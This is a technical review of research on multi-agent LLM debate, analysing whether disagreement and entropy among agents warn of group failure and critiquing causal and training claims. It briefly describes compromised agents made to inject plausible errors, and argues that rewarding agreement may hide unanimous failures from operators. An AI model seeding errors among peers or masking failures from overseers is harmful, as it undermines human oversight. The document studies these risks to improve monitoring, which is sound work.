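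Now suppose that all five agents make the same mistake on 15% of questions, perhaps because they learned the same misconception, and err independently on the rest. To keep an overall accuracy of 80%, each agent must be right on 94.1% of the other questions. All five are then right on 0.85 × 0.941⁵ = 62.8% of all questions and unanimously wrong on 15%, so unanimous answers are right only 81% of the time. Split votes produce the right answer 99% of the time, because the agents never split on the questions where they all make the same mistake. An alarm that fires on any disagreement would therefore miss 99% of the group's failures.

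Even a much smaller overlap can make unanimous answers less reliable than split ones. With individual accuracy still at 80%, this happens once the agents share a mistake on about 2.6% of questions.

Adding agents makes unanimity less trustworthy in this model. If the agents share a mistake on 15% of questions, a unanimous answer is right 81% of the time with five agents, 76% with ten and 48% with thirty. As agents are added, they are less likely to all be right independently, but their shared mistakes remain unanimous. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in a model of police line-ups. They assumed even odds of guilt beforehand and a 1% chance that the line-up was biased against the suspect. Under those assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses could raise the probability of guilt to 95%, and beyond a certain number each additional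 witness lowered it.

These examples leave out differences in difficulty, which can make errors correlated without reversing the signal. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, models a panel in which every agent has the same probability p of answering a given question correctly, but p varies from question to question. An agent that is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer with probability s. The chance that all M agents give that same wrong answer is

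sᴹ × E[(1 − p)ᴹ]

where E stands for the average over questions. On yes/no questions there is only one wrong answer, so s is 1. If s is 0.5, five agents that are all wrong choose the tempting answer together only once in 32 cases. Unanimous failure is therefore much rarer when wrong answers can scatter. Across seven benchmarks, a version of this formula that allows for several tempting answers predicted the rate of unanimous failure with an average error of 0.9 percentage points.

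The table compares the two sources of correlation for five agents that are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions. The rows for varying difficulty use Liu's model, with the spread of difficulty set to match the error correlations in the rows for shared mistakes. The AUROC uses pairwise disagreement as the warning score.

| Source of errors | Error correlation | Mean pairwise disagreement | Unanimous answers right | Split votes right | Group failure rate | AUROC |
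|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 32% | 99.9% | 91.4% | 5.8% | 0.85 |
| Shared mistake on 5% of questions | 0.21 | 25% | 88.9% | 94.7% | 7.9% | 0.47 |
| Varying difficulty | 0.21 | 25% | 97.5% | 77.1% | 13.1% | 0.79 |
| Shared mistake on 15% of questions | 0.71 | 9% | 80.7% | 99.3% | 15.2% | 0.38 |
| Varying difficulty | 0.71 | 9% | 86.3% | 56.9% | 19.4% | 0.65 |

Agents tend to disagree on hard questions, but a shared misconception leaves them unanimous and wrong. Two groups can therefore have the same individual accuracy, error correlation and average disagreement, yet disagreement can be a useful warning of error in one and slightly worse than guessing in the other. Real models share errors. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 between the text outputs they studied, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from different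 providers made some of the same confident mistakes. But a correlation alone does not show whether hard questions or shared misconceptions are more common, so only testing a particular group on questions with known answers can show whether its disagreement is a warning.

### Why diverse groups can still be better

Research on ensembles, which are groups of models with combined outputs, generally treats disagreement as an advantage. This seems to conflict with its use as a warning. The best-known argument comes from Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. They studied models that each estimate a number, with the average as the group's estimate. For any question,

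group's squared error = members' average squared error − ambiguity

Ambiguity is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the group's estimate. Suppose the true value is 10. If two members both estimate 12, their average squared error is 4, the ambiguity is 0 and the group's squared error is 4. If they instead estimate 8 and 12, their average squared error is still 4, but the ambiguity is 4 and the group's squared error is 0. For a fixed average member error, the group's error is lower when ambiguity is higher.

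Using disagreement as a warning means comparing different questions put to the same group, and the members' average error can vary between questions. Suppose the true value is 10 on two questions, and the same pair estimates 10 and 12 on the first and 10 and 18 on the second. Ambiguity rises from 1 to 16, but the members' average squared error rises by more, from 2 to 32. The group's squared error, which equals the average squared error minus the ambiguity, therefore rises from 1 to 16. More disagreement accompanies a larger group error here, although it would accompany a smaller one if the average error were fixed.

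Krogh and Vedelsby use their equation to recommend making the networks in an ensemble disagree, provided that their individual errors do not grow. They also point out that, because the group's squared error cannot be negative, the members' average error on each question is at least as large as the ambiguity, but that low ambiguity does not imply low error. They used this lower bound to choose training examples, adding at each step whichever of 800 random inputs had the highest ambiguity. The ensemble learned a simple function better this way than from randomly chosen examples.

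The equation applies only to squared error and averaged estimates. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, note that people often wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work. They derive similar equations for several other measures of error, but when answers are scored only as right or wrong, the effect of diversity depends on the correct answer. For example, a 4–1 vote on a yes/no question has the same measured disagreement whether the dissenter is right or wrong.

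Majority votes on yes/no questions do have a related result. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, prove that

group error rate ≤ 1 − (1 − 2r)² / (1 − 2d)

Here r is the agents' mean error rate, which must be below one half. d is the probability that two agents drawn at random, with replacement, disagree. At a fixed r, a higher d lowers this limit. Suppose that on every question exactly one of five agents is wrong, and each agent is wrong equally often. Then r is 0.2, d is 0.32 and the limit is zero, so the vote is always right. If all five are instead wrong on the same 20% of questions, r is still 0.2, but d is zero and the group fails on those questions.

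Germain and colleagues compared ensembles of simple classifiers on several datasets. Neither the members' mean error (r) nor their disagreement (d) clearly tracked the error of the vote, but the limit, which combines the two, tracked it closely.

A group whose agents disagree more can fail less often than another group, even though its own split votes fail more often than its unanimous ones. In the table, the agents with independent errors disagree more than the agents that share a mistake on 15% of questions (32% against 9%), and their group fails less often (5.8% against 15.2%). Yet within the independent group, split votes fail 8.6% of the time and unanimous ones only 0.1%. If disagreement falls after the agents in a working system are changed, the new agents may be more accurate, or they may share more of their mistakes. Either way, a threshold chosen for the old group may no longer separate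 failures from successes.

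## Does dispersion cause failure or only mark hard questions?

Entropy dispersion and wrong answers could occur together for two reasons. Dispersion may cause the group to fail, for example because one agent's uncertain, rambling text misleads the others. Or the question may be hard, which makes the agents' uncertainty uneven and wrong answers more likely. Dispersion could be used to warn of failure in either case, but lowering it would prevent failures only if it causes them.

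Lowering dispersion without making the question easier should raise accuracy if dispersion causes groups to fail, but leave it unchanged if dispersion only marks hard questions. Accuracy could even fall, because agents that start from different ideas are more likely to include one with the right idea.

Agents exchange text, not probabilities, so no agent can see how uncertain another is. Dispersion can therefore harm the group only through the text that comes with it, such as a long, hedged or mistaken argument.

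Zhao and colleagues conclude that entropy is "a causal driver" of group performance. They observed ordinary runs without varying the dispersion themselves, so their conclusion depends on statistical methods that infer causes from observational data.

### From 245 features to a causal graph

The analysis covers 44,780 runs of five small models on six benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues first cut their 245 features to 28. They ranked the features by how strongly each was associated with correctness and, when two were nearly duplicates, kept the higher-ranked one. All 28 are entropy measures, and eleven of them, judging by their names, measure spread between agents within a round. The list leaves out text length, the benchmark, the architecture and whether the model answered correctly when working alone.

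Two algorithms then searched for causal links among these features and correctness. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the link between two variables if they become statistically unrelated once some of the other variables are held fixed. Patterns among the remaining links help determine the direction of causation. PC assumes that the data include every common cause, but the FCI algorithm does not, and it can mark links that a hidden common cause might explain.

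The researchers also imposed a time order, so no arrow could point from a later measure to an earlier one. Measures of the model working alone came first, then round 1, then round 2 and whole-run measures, and finally correctness. This is sensible, because a wrong answer cannot raise the entropy of earlier text. But it also means that any link remaining between entropy and correctness after PC's tests must point from entropy to correctness.

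Both algorithms identified three direct causes of correctness: the average token entropy of the model working alone, total entropy in round 1, and the highest token entropy in the final answer. PC also identified a fourth, which the paper calls "round-1 maximum agent entropy dispersion", but FCI did not. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a hidden common cause, such as problem difficulty, may be responsible.

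That fourth feature is `max_agent_std_entropy`, which measures fluctuation within one agent's text, not spread between agents. Neither algorithm identified any of the eleven between-agent measures as a direct cause, so the graphs provide little evidence that differences between agents directly cause failure.

A further analysis, which excluded all measurements of the model working alone, has a similar problem. The two round-1 causes it identified were the highest total entropy of any agent and an upper-quartile measure of the agents' token entropies. Zhao and colleagues call both dispersion, but they measure how uncertain the least certain agents are, not how much the agents differ.

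The researchers also ran the analysis separately for each combination of model and benchmark, which produced 52 leading causes (28 with the single-model features and 24 without). All but one had a negative estimated effect on correctness. Differences between models or benchmarks therefore cannot explain the whole association, though differences in difficulty between questions in the same benchmark still could. None of the 52 leading causes measures spread between agents within a round.

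### How large are the estimated effects?

Zhao and colleagues estimated the effects of five features while adjusting for 15 others. They used linear regression and two methods based on propensity scores, which try to compare runs that were similarly likely to have a high value of the feature. In the propensity-score results, an effect of −0.31 means a high value lowers the chance of a correct answer by 31 percentage points. The regression results are per unit of entropy, so they are not directly comparable.

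| Feature | Regression | Propensity stratification | Inverse probability weighting | p-value | Direct cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy, model alone | −0.771 | −0.123 | −0.146 | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | PC and FCI |
| Total entropy, round 1 | 0.000 | −0.007 | +0.056 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | PC and FCI |
| Highest token entropy in the final answer | −0.350 | −0.309 | −0.339 | 6.8 × 10⁻²⁹ | PC and FCI |
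| Largest fluctuation within an agent's text, round 1 | −0.278 | −0.152 | −0.127 | 0.0036 | PC only |
| Change in answer-token entropy | −0.194 | −0.211 | −0.238 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Neither |

Entropy in the final answer has the most consistent large effect, but it can be measured only after the group has finished. The feature that only PC identified has a moderate estimated effect.

Total entropy in round 1 has an effect near zero, and the two propensity methods give it opposite signs, yet its p-value is tiny. A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect, and with 44,780 runs even a trivial effect can be significant. Zhao and colleagues explain the small estimate by saying that round-1 entropy acts mainly through later entropy. But an average treatment effect normally includes effects that pass through later variables, so their explanation works only if the analysis also held those variables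 fixed or if harmful and helpful paths cancelled out.

### Does early dispersion act through round 2?

Mediation analysis divides an effect into an indirect part, which passes through an intermediate variable, and a direct part, which does not. Zhao and colleagues estimated how strongly round-1 spread predicts round-2 spread, and how strongly round-2 spread predicts correctness when round-1 spread is held fixed. The indirect effect is the product of the two estimates.

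For the spread between the agents' mean entropies, the total effect was −0.149, of which −0.048 (32.5%) went through round 2. Across four such paths, the share ranged from 29% to 33%. The researchers interpret this as early misalignment that carries over into the next round and compounds.

For the fluctuation within an agent's text, however, the same calculation gave an indirect effect of +0.049 against a total of −0.496, so the path through round 2 seemed slightly helpful. That total is much larger in magnitude than the −0.278 from the regression in the table. The estimated effect of this feature therefore seems to depend heavily on which other variables the analysis includes.

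### Difficulty as a hidden common cause

Difficulty alone could produce such results. Suppose half of all questions are hard, and groups get 40% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones right. Suppose also that dispersion is high in 80% of runs on hard questions and 20% of runs on easy ones, but has no effect on the answers. Groups with high dispersion will then be right 50% of the time and groups with low dispersion 80% of the time. A researcher who ignored difficulty would wrongly estimate the effect of high dispersion on accuracy as −0.30.

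It would also show mediation. If round-2 dispersion depends only on difficulty, and in the same way, the standard calculation attributes 26% of the false effect to a path through round 2. Hard questions staying hard in the second round might therefore be enough to produce the finding of about 30%.

Zhao and colleagues ran three checks, known as refutation tests, and all five estimates passed. They added a random variable as a supposed common cause, replaced the feature with random values, and repeated the estimate on 80% of the data. Passing these checks does not confirm that the estimates are robust to "unmeasured confounding", although they write that it does. The false effect in the example would also pass all three, because adding a random variable would not change it, random values would show no effect, and a large subset would again give about −0.30.

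The random variable in the first check is independent of the rest of the data, according to *DoWhy* (2020), the paper that introduced the software Zhao and colleagues used. A more relevant check in the same software simulates a hidden variable that is correlated with both the supposed cause and the outcome, as difficulty would be. They do not report running it. In *CauSec* (2026), a study of tools that scan code for security flaws, estimates were generally stable under the other checks, but a simulated hidden cause reversed the overall effect for two of the four tools.

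There is good reason to suspect that question difficulty, in particular, contributes to both dispersion and failure. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, average group accuracy fell from 82% on grade-school word problems to 25% on a 2025 mathematics olympiad qualifier, while two of their entropy features grew larger and more variable. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, found that several confidence signals correlate with difficulty even among questions that the model answers correctly. The association was stronger for inconsistency between answers than for token-level uncertainty, so difficulty may confound studies of disagreement even more than studies of entropy.

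The 28 features did not include whether the model answers a question correctly on its own, which is the best available proxy for how hard the question is for that model. Adding this and related features to the classifier that predicts group correctness raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 91.6% for the Qwen3 models and from 74.5% to 81.2% for the LLaMA models. Zhao and colleagues note that all other features then become marginal. An obvious next step would be to estimate the effect of dispersion separately for questions the model gets right alone and questions it gets wrong alone.

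The effective sample is also smaller than 44,780, because the run counts imply only 1,824 distinct questions, most of which appear 25 times, once for each combination of five models and five architectures. Runs on the same question are not independent, so p-values that treat them as independent are too small. PC would keep a link for a partial correlation of about 0.012 with 44,780 independent runs, but the threshold would rise to about 0.06 with 1,824. About a fifth of the runs involve a single agent, for which spread between agents is zero or undefined. Architecture is another possible common cause, since it affects both dispersion and accuracy.

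### Comparing runs of the same question

One way to control for difficulty is to compare several attempts at the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. On one question, nine responses are right and all ten have a certainty score of 1. On the other, one is right and all ten score 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question, so the score separates the easy question from the hard one but can't help identify the right responses to either. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) proposes a measure that avoids this problem. It counts how often a right response has higher confidence than a wrong response to the same question.

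Zhao and colleagues ran groups three times on each of 50 questions per benchmark and used their classifier to choose the best run. Averaged over the six benchmarks, a random choice was right 48.4% of the time, the classifier's choice 49.8% and a perfect choice 52.6%. The classifier achieved about a third of the possible gain. Because the question, model and architecture were the same across the runs it chose from, its features seem to contain some information beyond difficulty. But those features include text length and running time, so the result does not isolate dispersion.

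Even if higher dispersion clearly predicted failure among runs of the same question, this would not prove that dispersion causes failure. An early mistake by one agent could both raise dispersion and lead the group to the wrong answer.

### The experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would keep the questions and the model fixed, randomly assign groups of agents to low or high dispersion, and measure each group's accuracy. For example, it could run three agents all at a temperature of 0.6 in one condition and at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in the other. The experimenters would need to check that dispersion was higher in the second condition while average entropy and the agents' individual accuracy stayed the same, which may be difficult because temperature can affect all three.

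A cleaner option is to generate many blind-round responses to each question and assemble groups from them. Two groups could have the same answers, say two right and one wrong, and responses of similar length and average entropy, but different dispersion. Each group would then debate as usual. If the high-dispersion groups failed more often, something in the text that accompanies dispersion would be causing the extra failures. Detecting a two-point change from 60% accuracy would take about 9,400 independent runs per condition, although comparing conditions on the same questions would reduce this number.

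No study published by early December 2026 seems to have done this. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their causal claims rest on observational data and recommend experiments that control entropy through temperature. Their temperature test, which more than doubled the mean entropy of debates, comes fairly close. It found no significant accuracy difference for any architecture. With only 100 questions, the test could have missed a small effect, but a loss of 12 points or more would probably have shown up. But it changed the temperature of all agents together, so it tested the level of entropy more than its dispersion.

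In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested a similar change by running debates among ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.7. On arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers, the average share of agents giving the most common first-round answer fell from 58.4% at the lower temperature to 49.5% at the higher one, while final accuracy went from 58.8% to 59.3%. On difficult exam questions, the share fell by 3.1 points and accuracy rose by 1.0. Neither change in accuracy was significant. More initial disagreement did not noticeably harm these groups, but the higher temperature also made it more likely that at least one agent started with the right answer, which could have hidden some harm.

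Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, gave agents different temperatures, which is closer to changing dispersion itself. Across 23 models, spreading the temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0 instead of using 1.0 throughout lowered majority-vote accuracy by 0.11 to 0.41 points, and none of the drops was significant. But the agents voted without reading one another's work, and the researchers did not measure entropy. Such measurements matter because making agents more different may not make them disagree more. In another of the paper's experiments, first-round disagreement did not change when agents were given increasingly different personas.

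Some evidence suggests that differences among agents' initial answers help. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) used logic puzzles whose difficulty depended on their size, and found that moderate variation in first-round answers was associated with better results. This too is only an association, because the experimenters did not control the variation. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that starting with more distinct answers cannot reduce a debate's chance of success, but the proof assumes that the chance of success never falls as the number of distinct answers grows, which is close to the point in dispute.

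Question difficulty probably explains most of the association between dispersion and failure, though dispersion may also do some harm itself. Until an experiment separates the two effects, there is little reason to expect that making agents more uniform will make their answers more accurate.

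## Do failed debates show more disagreement than successful ones?

In experiments by Tang and colleagues, debates that ended in a wrong answer showed much more disagreement than debates that ended in a right one. Each main debate had five agents, built on open models from five developers: Llama-4-Scout, Qwen-3-8B, Gemma-3n-E4B, Mixtral-8x7B and Phi-4. The agents answered alone in a blind round, read and criticised one another's answers over five more rounds, and then voted. The questions came from the benchmarks GSM8K (grade-school maths word problems), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). In some debates, the researchers compromised one or more agents with the AutoTransform attack, which makes an agent introduce plausible-looking errors.

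### How large the difference is

On GSM8K, the system-level score averaged 0.67 in failed debates and 0.09 in successful ones. This score combines the spread of the answers, whether any agent dissents at the end, and whether removing one agent would change the result. Since the group was right on 68.4% of questions, these averages imply an overall average of 0.27, fairly close to the reported 0.285.

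These averages also put bounds on how many debates ended in a split vote. Under the formal definition, any dissent in the last round adds a third of a point, so a split final vote scores at least 0.33 and a unanimous one at most 0.33. With five agents and a fixed rule for breaking ties, the maximum score is 0.87. It follows that at least 63% of the failed GSM8K debates ended in a split vote, compared with at most 27% of the successful ones. Checking only whether the final vote was unanimous would therefore have predicted failure with an AUROC of at least 0.68.

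Tang and colleagues report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group, but not an AUROC. Cohen's d was above 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect, and with one compromised agent it ranged from 2.24 to 3.53 on GSM8K. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.8 would correspond to an AUROC of 0.71, and a d of 2.24 to 3.53 would correspond to 0.94–0.99. Many debates end in unanimity, which makes the real scores lumpier than bell curves, so these conversions are approximate.

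The correlations with accuracy are also strong. The table gives them for Qwen, first without an attack and then with one compromised agent.

| Score | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within agents (changes of answer) | −0.70 / −0.79 | −0.66 / −0.72 | −0.62 / −0.68 |
| Between agents (pairwise disagreement) | −0.68 / −0.77 | −0.71 / −0.75 | −0.65 / −0.71 |
| System level | −0.82 / −0.89 | −0.79 / −0.84 | −0.76 / −0.81 |

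The system-level score has the strongest correlation in every column. This is not surprising, because it depends heavily on the final vote, which also decides whether the group is right. The three scores are also correlated with one another (0.57 to 0.83 on GSM8K under attack). Tang and colleagues argue that they still capture different aspects of uncertainty because their distributions differ significantly. But scores can have different distributions and contain the same information, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do. To show that each score adds something, the researchers would have to predict failure from all three together and then leave out each one in turn.

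In the last test, Tang and colleagues ranked debates that included a compromised agent by uncertainty and kept only the least uncertain ones. Accuracy was as high as 100% when they kept half the debates, but fell sharply as they included more uncertain ones. With one compromised agent, the mixed group answered only 58.7% of TruthfulQA questions correctly, so such a filter would be valuable to an operator who can leave half the questions unanswered.

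### The scores describe a finished debate

In a summary for general readers, Tang and colleagues write that the signals "reliably flagged when the team was about to fail". The evidence does not support "about to", because none of the three scores is complete until the last round, after thirty model calls. The researchers could have used the same data to test for early warning by comparing pairwise disagreement in the blind round between debates that later failed and debates that later succeeded. They report no such comparison for the blind round or any other single round.

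Their results for debates of different lengths suggest that agents disagreed more early in a debate than late. On GSM8K, average pairwise disagreement was 0.195 in debates with three rounds of discussion, 0.172 with five and 0.158 with ten. If longer debates begin in the same way as shorter ones, disagreement averaged 0.195 up to the third round, about 0.13 in the fourth and fifth, and about 0.14 after that. TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA show the same pattern at lower levels. It is still unknown whether the early disagreement was concentrated in the debates that went on to fail.

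A warning that comes after the vote can still be useful, because the operator can withhold the answer or ask a person to check it. But it comes too late to save the compute used in the debate, or to stop the discussion before an agent abandons the right answer.

Tang and colleagues also do not report how the five models score individually, so we cannot tell whether the debate did better than its best member alone, or whether one model's own uncertainty would have flagged the same questions. The closest figures are for debates among five copies of one model, which scored between 58.2% (Gemma) and 65.8% (Qwen) on GSM8K. The mixed group scored higher, at 68.4%, but this is low for grade-school word problems. Zhao and colleagues' groups of small LLaMA and Qwen3 models averaged 82% on such problems.

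A low baseline could affect the disagreement signal as well as the accuracy. If the program that extracts the agents' answers sometimes fails to recognise a correct one, that answer counts as both wrong and different from the others. This would create a link between disagreement and failure that has nothing to do with reasoning. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but solo scores would have helped to rule it out.

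On all three benchmarks, ranking the five models by how little their copies disagreed in debates gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. But using different models did not produce more disagreement than using copies, at least in this experiment. On GSM8K, average pairwise disagreement was 0.172 for the five different models and ranged from 0.178 to 0.198 for the copies. Much of what the scores measure may therefore be ordinary variation in each model's answers.

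### Training agents to agree

Tang and colleagues went on to use their scores as a training target. Their method, Uncertainty-Driven Policy Optimization (UDPO), is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for them, and changes so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The agents hold a complete debate, and each then receives a weighted sum of four rewards:

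- stability, which is 1 minus the rate at which agents change their answers
- agreement, which is 1 minus average pairwise disagreement over all rounds
- confidence, which is 1 minus the system-level score
- correctness, which is 1 if the majority answer is right and 0 otherwise

The training program subtracts the batch's average reward from each debate's reward, so that only better-than-average debates become more likely. It also limits the size of each update and penalises agents for moving too far from a reference copy of themselves. The program replays past debates in proportion to their uncertainty, so difficult debates come up more often.

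In a warm-up phase, the researchers measure how uncertain each agent is. They then give less certain agents more weight on the first three rewards, which encourage steadiness, and less weight on correctness. For example, an agent with a system-level score of 0.285 has its correctness weight cut by 30%.

Tang and colleagues write that the correctness reward ensures that stability is "reinforced only when it aligns with correctness". But the four rewards are added together, so a group earns the first three whether or not its answer is right. If all four have a weight of 1, a group that unanimously gives the same wrong answer from the blind round onwards gets 1 each for stability, agreement and confidence and 0 for correctness, a total of 3. A group that holds a 3–2 majority for the right answer throughout gets 1 for stability, 0.4 for agreement, at most 0.34 for confidence and 1 for correctness,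 a total of at most 2.74. The paper does not state the base weights of the first three rewards, and a heavier weight on correctness would put the correct group ahead. Multiplying the other rewards by correctness, instead of adding them, would remove the problem.

Training greatly improved accuracy on all three benchmarks, with and without compromised agents. The table shows the percentage of questions the mixed group of five answered correctly before and after training.

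| Compromised agents | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 → 92.3 | 71.8 → 88.7 | 75.4 → 91.5 |
| One | 54.9 → 79.6 | 58.7 → 82.4 | 63.2 → 85.1 |
| Two | 41.8 → 68.9 | 45.9 → 71.8 | 51.6 → 76.4 |
| Three | 9.4 → 56.2 | 23.8 → 70.7 | 29.7 → 73.9 |

Two existing methods for training groups of agents did less well. On GSM8K without an attack, MAPPO, which trains agents to cooperate using a shared evaluator, reached 73.6%, and RMAAC, which trains them to withstand disturbances, reached 75.8%.

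The results with three compromised agents are surprising because those agents form a majority. If they had all voted for the same wrong answer, the group would have failed every time. The trained group was right on 56% to 74% of questions, so the compromised agents must often have given the right answer or split their votes among different wrong ones. Training may have made the agents better at resisting the attack's instructions, which is useful but different from healthy agents outvoting dishonest ones.

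It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from rewarding agreement. When the group was trained with one of the three uncertainty rewards removed, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.3% to 88.2% without the agreement reward, 86.5% without the stability reward and 84.8% without the confidence reward. So each reward seems to help, and the one that penalises disagreement most directly helps least. But every version kept the correctness reward and none had it alone, so most of the 24-point gain could have come from ordinary training on questions with known answers.

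A breakdown by uncertainty does not settle this either, because its numbers do not match the main results. Tang and colleagues divided the questions by the untrained group's system-level uncertainty score and found that training improved accuracy by 2.1% where the score was below 0.2 and by 18.3% where it was 0.8 or higher. This suggests that training helps little on questions where the group already agreed. However, the mixed group gained 19 points on average across the three benchmarks, which is more than the gain in any of the five bands.

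A group can become more accurate without becoming more certain. In *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost*, Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy in debates on mathematics problems could improve while token entropy rose substantially.

### Whether a trained group still disagrees when it is wrong

Training for agreement could make disagreement a weaker warning of failure. On GSM8K, UDPO cut average pairwise disagreement from 0.172 to 0.038 and the system-level score from 0.285 to 0.058. Some of this decrease must reflect better answers, since the group's failure rate also fell from 31.6% to 7.7%. But the remaining failures may now be unanimous.

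The paper does not test this directly. The averages of 0.67 and 0.09 come from untrained debates, and the paper reports no matching pair for the trained group without an attack. That group's overall average can't settle the question. If every successful debate in the group scored 0, the failed ones could average as much as 0.75, which would make disagreement a better signal of failure than it was before training. If the successful debates averaged 0.06, the failed ones would score about the same, and disagreement would no longer distinguish them.

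A rough check is to compare groups with similar accuracy. The trained group with two compromised agents answered correctly about as often as the untrained group with none.

| Benchmark | Untrained, none compromised | Trained, two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% right, system-level score 0.285 | 68.9% right, system-level score 0.198 |
| TruthfulQA | 71.8% right, system-level score 0.235 | 71.8% right, system-level score 0.182 |
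| CommonsenseQA | 75.4% right, system-level score 0.225 | 76.4% right, system-level score 0.162 |

At nearly equal accuracy, the trained groups scored 23% to 31% lower on uncertainty, even though they included two agents trying to mislead the others. An operator who judged the groups by their uncertainty would have overestimated the trained ones' reliability.

But the comparison does not show that the trained group's failures became harder to distinguish from its successes. If the trained group's successful debates scored 0 for disagreement on GSM8K, its failed ones would average 0.64, almost the same as before training. The lower overall average could then come entirely from greater agreement on right answers. The failures also differ in kind, because attacks caused many of the trained group's failures.

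The reward gives reason to expect some loss of signal, because agents can raise their reward on a question they can't solve by agreeing on any answer. Tang and colleagues could test this by calculating the AUROC of each score before and after training, on questions the group had not seen in training. They could also compare UDPO with a group trained on correctness alone. If both reached similar accuracy but only the UDPO group failed unanimously, the agreement reward would be making failures harder to detect for little benefit.

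### Adding disagreement between models to one model's own uncertainty

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) found that disagreement between models adds to what we can learn from one model's repeated answers, mainly on factual questions with a single correct answer. Their paper, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, is the best evidence on this question.

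Their method compares the meanings of responses on a scale of similarity:

own uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among one model's responses

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between that model's responses and those of other models

The between-model term is total uncertainty minus the average uncertainty within each model. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Its own uncertainty is 0, so repeating the question doesn't reveal the error. If the other models are just as consistent but give different answers, total uncertainty is high, and all of it comes from the between-model term.

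Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. To keep the amount of sampling equal, they compared ten responses from one model with two from each of the five. Adding the between-model term raised the average AUROC on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents), 0.14 on questions within a conversation, and 0.13 on translation from German. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the term raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

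The gains were small on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, two of the three benchmarks that Tang and colleagues used. When the models answered only the 90% of GSM8K questions on which they were most certain, accuracy was 54.0% using one model's own uncertainty and 53.3% using the total uncertainty. The average error rate over all possible cut-offs improved, though, from 0.391 to 0.335. So a strong association between disagreement and failure on these benchmarks, like the one Tang and colleagues found, may be due in good part to uncertainty that repeated samples from one model would also have revealed.

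The between-model term was most useful where the model's own uncertainty was low. Even among the 5% of responses where that uncertainty was lowest, the between-model term was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. An alarm that consults a second model only when the first seems unsure, as some earlier methods do, would therefore miss the confident mistakes that a second model is most useful for catching.

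However, disagreement between models was a poor replacement for a model's own uncertainty. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the average error rate over all cut-offs was 0.254 with own uncertainty, 0.343 with disagreement alone and 0.208 with both. Disagreement also worked less well on tasks where the models were good at different questions. On such tasks, a model that is right often disagrees with several that are wrong, so high disagreement does not mean its answer is wrong.

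For Mistral-7B, total uncertainty had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best of the other methods, which included average token entropy. Some of this advantage may come from consulting better models. When the researchers paired Mistral-7B with one other model on TriviaQA, larger and more capable partners improved the AUROC more. These AUROCs also measure how well errors in one model's answer were predicted, not errors in a group's vote. If four models disagree with a fifth, the vote may already have corrected the fifth model's mistake.

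Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, proposed a score for the group as a whole, called Collaborative Entropy. Each of K models answers the question several times, and a program puts answers with the same meaning into one cluster. This gives each model a distribution pᵢ over the clusters. With equal weights, the score is

CoE = (1/K) Σ H[pᵢ] + (1/K) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

The first term is the average of the models' own entropies. In the second, p̄ is the average distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The second term is the mutual information in the standard formula for dividing up a group's uncertainty, so with equal weights, Collaborative Entropy is the entropy of the models' pooled answers. It is zero only when every model is certain of the same answer, which may be wrong.

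Sun and colleagues tested the score on 200 TriviaQA questions, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

| AUROC on TriviaQA | Llama and Qwen | Llama, Qwen and Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the models' own entropies | 0.670 | 0.687 |
| Between-model term alone | 0.661 | 0.716 |
| Collaborative Entropy | 0.683 | 0.772 |

The gain with two models is too small to mean much, because with 200 questions each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. The paper also reports the three-model figure for the average of the models' own entropies twice, once as 0.687 and once, as a component of the new score, as 0.673. These figures should be identical, but they differ by as much as the two-model gain.

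With three models, the gain over the average of the models' own entropies is more convincing, at 0.085, but it did not produce a better filter. When Sun and colleagues kept the 80% of answers with the lowest scores, accuracy was 39.4% with either method. When they kept 95%, Collaborative Entropy did slightly worse (43.7% against 46.8%). Adding Mistral also lowered overall accuracy from 57.5% to 37.5%, the same as Mistral scored alone. The table's two columns therefore involve different sets of failures, so the higher AUROC on the right does not establish that the score improves as groups grow. On SQuAD, where the answers are passages from Wikipedia articles, the AUROC was 0.878 with three models and 0.811 with six agents, two from each model.

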